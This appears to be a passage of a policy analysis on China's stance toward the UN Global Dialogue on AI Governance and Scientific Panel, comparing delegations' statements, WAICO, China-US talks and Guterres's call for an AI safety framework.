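| Subject | China (Li) | Group of 77 and China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and trustworthy AI | Balance between development and safety | Important, but countries need help to achieve it | Risk-based rules, child safety, early sharing of information |
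| Capacity gaps | First proposal | First priority, with financing and technology transfer | Offers to share its experience of governance |
| Wider implications | Cheaper adoption of AI | Gains in health, education, farming and public services | Harm to children, energy and water use, threats to creative work |
| Interoperability | Common frameworks and standards | Coherence within the UN system | Cooperation, without mention of compatible rules |
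| Human rights | Not mentioned | Not by name, but safeguards against discrimination | Human rights law as the basis of its approach |
| Transparency and human oversight | Ethics reviews only | "Essential" | "Human-centric" AI, without mention of human oversight |
| Open source and open models | Second proposal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

China and the Group of 77 were closest on capacity-building, but the bloc wanted it to go beyond "isolated training activities" and strengthen universities, regulators and public administrations. It also wanted voluntary financing to become part of AI governance. Most of China's numerical pledges are for training, and Li said nothing about financing, even though Guterres had told the meeting that morning that he would soon submit recommendations for a Global Fund for AI.

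China stood out on open source, which the other two statements did not mention, although several individual countries did. Li's examples were both Chinese, so he was promoting Chinese products as well as a principle. He attached no safety conditions to the proposal.

Li acknowledged the risks of AI but named none. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) names several, including the manipulation of children and attacks on power grids. Guterres had called for common safety baselines for the most advanced systems and a pledge to protect children from AI. Li responded to neither proposal, perhaps because he had a prepared text and little time.

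China was the only one of the three to leave out both human rights and human oversight. The bloc did not use the words "human rights", and the EU did not mention human oversight. The three-minute limit does not fully explain China's omission, because Qatar's minister had the same time and called respect for human rights a fundamental principle. But the omission does not amount to a rejection. The 2023 Initiative, which Li cited, calls for AI to remain under human control, and other Chinese delegates may have raised these subjects during the two days. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, also lists safeguarding human rights among the points that participants stressed.

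Ma, Li and Jia all spoke of rights, but only the rights of countries to develop AI, benefit from it or choose a supplier. None of them mentioned a person's rights against a government or company that uses AI.

### The co-chairs' summary

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence". The first is that AI can do much for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, "not access alone". The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills persist and require sustained investment and cooperation. The third is respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, especially the protection of children. The fourth is that nobody can govern AI alone, and that the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform".

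Capacity-building, China's main subject, appears in the first two of the four areas, but this is poor evidence of Chinese influence because governments in general had ranked it first. The description of the UN as a convening platform is weaker than "main channel", because a convening platform brings people together but does not necessarily coordinate what they do elsewhere. The four areas include human rights, which Li had left out, but not open-source AI, sovereignty or human oversight.

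### The task for 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The president of the General Assembly appointed two UN ambassadors, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, as its co-chairs on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

They have a harder job than their predecessors. Besides writing a summary, they must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". These will not be binding, but governments will have to accept the wording, whereas the Geneva summary needed only its two authors' approval. The Assembly did not define what agreement requires. If it requires consensus, one determined government could keep a subject out. Human rights and open models could both plausibly be disputed.

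The common understandings will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. The Assembly scheduled the review for its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, although Tanner and colleagues write that it coincides with the May meeting. At the review the Assembly may decide whether the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue should continue. The resolution provides for a Dialogue meeting every year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and leaves open only which UN conference the later ones will accompany. Some participants in the Brookings discussion nevertheless believed that the Dialogue had a mandate for only one more meeting. In practice, the Assembly will probably settle the Dialogue's future at the review.

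China has given few clues about what it wants from this process. In August 2026 Xi'an hosted a similarly named UN meeting, the UN Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and Human Development. According to Fudan University, its organisers plan a report that should provide "critical reference points" for the Panel and the Dialogue. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports that on 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the UN should be the main channel. He was answering a question about talks with the United States and did not mention the 2027 meeting. The clearest hint is still the statement that Zambia read out in Geneva, which called for the Dialogue to put capacity-building at the centre of its work and make concrete proposals. China does not appear to have said publicly which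 priority areas it would put forward, or whether it wants the terms of the two bodies to change.

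## How China's other AI initiatives relate to its support for the UN bodies

Ten days after the Geneva meeting ended, China opened a conference in Shanghai where 29 countries signed the founding agreement of WAICO, the AI organisation China had proposed a year earlier. By late September, China also had a new AI dialogue with the United States. It describes both as compatible with a leading role for the UN.

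### WAICO from proposal to signing

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, the day a conference in Shanghai adopted the action plan that backed the two UN bodies. He argued that AI governance was fragmented and that countries needed to agree on a framework and rules, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). President Xi promoted the proposal again at that year's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Tanner and colleagues point out that the United States skipped the leaders' sessions there.

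WAICO is an odd remedy for fragmentation because it adds another organisation. Earlier the same month, China and the other members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, had rejected duplication in AI governance and called the UN its central pillar. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), a Fudan University report, describes both the BRICS declaration and WAICO favourably. The two are compatible only if WAICO does work that the UN does not.

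Xi told the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026 that WAICO "has come into being", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) more cautiously says that WAICO "will be" the world's first intergovernmental organisation on AI. The future tense is probably more accurate, because governments usually have to ratify a founding treaty after signing it.

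WAICO's stated aim is to help countries in the Global South develop AI faster and apply and govern it better. Its headquarters is planned for Shanghai, and its principles include respect for sovereignty and the UN Charter. The table compares it with the two UN bodies.

| | The Panel | The Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | UN General Assembly | UN General Assembly | Agreement between governments, proposed by China |
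| Main work | Yearly assessment of the evidence on AI | Yearly discussion of how to govern AI | Capacity-building, policy dialogue, technical cooperation, AI applications |
| Who takes part | 40 experts in a personal capacity | All UN members, companies, researchers and civil society | 29 signatory countries, open to all others |

WAICO hardly overlaps with the Panel, because Chinese officials have not described WAICO as a body that assesses scientific evidence. It overlaps more with the Dialogue. Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin wants WAICO to become a platform for "building consensus", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026), so governments could end up discussing the same questions in Shanghai as in Geneva or New York. WAICO will also work on capacity-building, as do UN agencies and the UN's new network of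 training centres, but neither the Panel nor the Dialogue runs such programmes.

The 29 signatories make up about 15% of the UN's membership, whereas 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva. The US-led Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had a similar number of signatories, 24, after a summit in June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. Governments do not seem to regard the two groups as mutually exclusive. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at that summit, and three weeks later its president spoke at the opening in Shanghai.

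### What China offered in Shanghai

The chair's statement has fifteen points, and the eleventh covers the UN. There the Chinese hosts supported the Panel and the Dialogue in "playing their due roles", so that countries could build consensus, share good practice and enjoy equal rights, opportunities and rules. This is vaguer than the 2025 action plan, which called for the two bodies to start work. Both were working by July 2026, but China did not propose subjects for the 2027 Dialogue or argue for extending its terms.

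China's minister had named no risks in Geneva, but the Shanghai statement covers threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It urges leading AI companies to be prudent in their research and to give their models guardrails, and it recommends clear limits on what AI agents may decide. China therefore has positions on safety that it could bring to the Dialogue. However, a chair's statement is normally the host's own summary, so it is easier to make specific and does not prove that the other participants agreed.

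Xi's main pledge was 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years. That averages 1,000 a year, which would give each member of the Group of 77 seven or eight if China divided them equally. He also promised AI application centres with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union and BRICS, and an AI-powered weather warning system for 30 countries. In the ministry's account, Xi did not route any of these initiatives through the UN.

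The pledges only partly match what developing countries say they lack. Moses Jeres, a diplomat at Zambia's UN mission, said two weeks later that the main obstacle for most African countries was a lack of computing power, according to China Daily (2026). He welcomed commitments made in Shanghai on access to computing infrastructure, but the ministry's account of Xi's speech contains no figure for that access.

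### Whether WAICO complements the UN

The Chinese mission held a briefing at UN headquarters on 31 July for representatives of more than 70 countries and international organisations. Ambassador Fu Cong told them that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) would "complement and reinforce" the UN's work. He called the UN "the main channel and the main platform" for governing AI and promised closer coordination with it.

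Amandeep Gill, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, who was also there, praised the Shanghai conference as a significant step towards making capacity-building an international priority and agreed that different initiatives should complement one another. But he added, "I think the UN should remain the inclusive home for AI governance". Fu had described a division of labour, and Gill was concerned with where countries discuss governance as a whole, so he was not rejecting WAICO. Gill could more easily accept WAICO as a provider of training and technical help than as a place where a smaller group of states agrees on policy first.

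Tanner and colleagues go further and write that China has ambitions to build "an alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. WAICO has its own headquarters, membership and role in policy dialogue, but China has not claimed rule-making power for it and still takes part in the UN bodies. Where China first takes a concrete proposal on standards or safety will be a better test of its ambitions.

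In a Chinese article, Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji warn more generally that initiatives outside the UN can produce good practice but also divide governments' attention and put the UN under competitive pressure. Their examples are the European Union, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the G7. They do not discuss WAICO, but their argument applies to it just as well.

### The China-US AI Dialogue

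China and the United States first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, more than a year before the General Assembly created the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. The China-US AI Dialogue is a standing channel for such talks. On 28 September 2026, a reporter suggested to Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun that the channel was closer to the American model of AI governance. The reporter asked whether it marked a shift in China's position, and whether talks between the two countries could provide a sufficient framework for the world.

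Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel. According to Global Times, he also called the bilateral talks "an important pathway" for developing AI for good and part of building a stable relationship with the United States. He did not say whether the talks would be sufficient. Two weeks earlier, he had said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). That statement does not exclude an agreement between two countries.

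The reporter's question was reasonable because the United States and China dominate AI computing power, so a safety agreement between them could matter more than anything the Dialogue produces. Other countries would not take part in those talks. Guo faced a similar question after a summit of China, Russia and the United States in Shenzhen, when a Turkish news agency asked whether regular meetings of the three might weaken multilateral bodies. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026*, Guo replied that all countries are equal and that China seeks no sphere of influence, which again left the question unanswered.

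China's bilateral AI talks with the United States are poor evidence of a shift away from the UN, because China has pursued both the talks and its UN work since 2024. Stronger evidence would be China refusing to discuss a subject at the UN because it was already discussing it with the United States.

### Guterres's call for a global framework

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted the framework to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to put these into practice, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety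 Framework* (2026), a UN News story carried by allAfrica.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should use the Panel and the Dialogue to build this cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His deadline falls in November 2027, after the second Dialogue and during the Assembly session that will review the Global Digital Compact. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to pursue the idea.

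Fu spoke for China in the same Security Council debate. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he supported the UN as the main channel for governing technology and warned against overstretching national security. Xinhua's longer report in Chinese adds two points closer to Guterres's subject: Fu called for a governance framework and standards based on broad consensus, and said that AI must always remain under human control.

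Neither report mentions Guterres's deadline or independent oversight, and the subject did not come up at the Foreign Ministry's regular press conferences on 24, 25 and 26 November. That may only mean that no journalist asked. Xinhua's own story about the call included both the deadline and the oversight.

China and Guterres have similar positions on the framework itself. In Shanghai, Xi had called for a consensus-based global framework "at an early date". They are more likely to disagree about oversight, because independent evaluation of advanced models would cover Chinese systems as well as American ones, and China wants international AI governance to respect national sovereignty. China could accept common testing methods and still object to outside evaluators, but it does not appear to have taken a public position.

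### Money and staff

China's known contributions to the Panel and the Dialogue remain political. The official account of Xi's speech in Shanghai includes no pledge of money or staff for either body. Like every UN member, China helps pay for the UN's existing staff through its regular dues. Voluntary contributions must be disclosed, so any Chinese donation should become public.

The closest thing to material support is the conference on AI and human development in Xi'an on 20 and 21 August 2026, which was separate from the Dialogue. China's Foreign Ministry co-hosted it with the UN, and Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed spoke there, according to Xinhua's *China, UN co-host dialogue on AI, human development* (2026). A ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said the presence of senior UN officials at AI conferences in China reflected China's support for the UN as the main channel, but their presence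 is better evidence of the UN's interest in China.

### Why China supports the two bodies

China says it supports the UN bodies because AI needs a forum where every country has a say. The UN has the strongest claim to be one. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that for many developing countries, using AI in health, education and farming is often more urgent than debating the most advanced models. In *China's vision for global AI governance*, Xiao (2026) therefore wants cooperation to widen access to AI as well as manage its risks. China has made similar arguments since 2023, through changes of government in Washington, which suggests they are more than a tactic.

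This explanation does not easily account for where China puts its resources. China has made its largest promises through Chinese programmes and regional groups, where it has more say over who benefits. These promises also fall short of what some Chinese scholars recommend. Yao and colleagues write that effective cooperation should go beyond equipment purchases, platform access and "short-term training", and help countries build their own computing infrastructure, language models and safety testing.

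A less flattering explanation is that support costs China little. Jiang and Jiang, who also worked on the Fudan report, describe three weaknesses in the UN's work on AI:

- **Scattered institutions.** A UN survey published in 2025 counted 729 AI projects across 53 UN entities. The UN has no specialised department to coordinate them all, so responsibilities overlap and agencies may compete with one another.
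- **Soft rules.** Most UN instruments on AI are guidelines, ethical principles or voluntary promises. It is unclear how existing treaties, such as those on biological weapons and racial discrimination, apply to AI.
- **Minimal consensus.** Agreement among so many governments comes at the expense of depth on sensitive subjects. Jiang and Jiang accept that civilian AI, to which the Panel and the Dialogue are limited, is an easier place to start, but fear that staying there would hold governance back.

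Jiang and Jiang regard these weaknesses as problems and want China to help the UN overcome them. A government that wanted to keep its freedom of action could easily accept the weaknesses, but Jiang and Jiang do not attribute that motive to China. China has asked for stronger results, including recommendations from the Panel and common technical standards, though asking for them also requires little of it.

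A more basic objection is that the United States risked just as little by supporting the two bodies, which could not bind it either, and it still voted against the Panel's appointment. Low risk explains why China had little reason to refuse, but not why it sent a minister to Geneva and raised the UN's role at almost every opportunity. Guterres's framework would be a harder test, because independent evaluation could place a real burden on Chinese companies. If China backed it, the argument that China supports the UN bodies because it risks little would be much weaker.

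Another possible motive is soft power, which Caroli and Mande think China is seeking. American policy gives China an opening to gain it. Jiang and Jiang cite a September 2025 speech to the Security Council by Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy director, who rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. They contrast this with China's approach and conclude that China's influence in the UN process is growing, though they note that Western governments and think tanks remain cautious.

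China's support began before the United States reduced its involvement, and the United States has not withdrawn entirely. It took part in the Geneva meeting and is building its own coalitions. Neither the Panel's membership nor the co-chairs' summary of the meeting shows a clear gain for China.

The American retreat probably explains why China's support has become more prominent since 2025 better than it explains why the support began. China's wish for influence is also hard to separate from its wish for a universal forum, because its weight in the General Assembly depends largely on developing countries, and a forum that gives them a larger voice usually helps China as well. The two motives would conflict if those countries asked for something China did not want, such as outside testing of the Chinese models they use.
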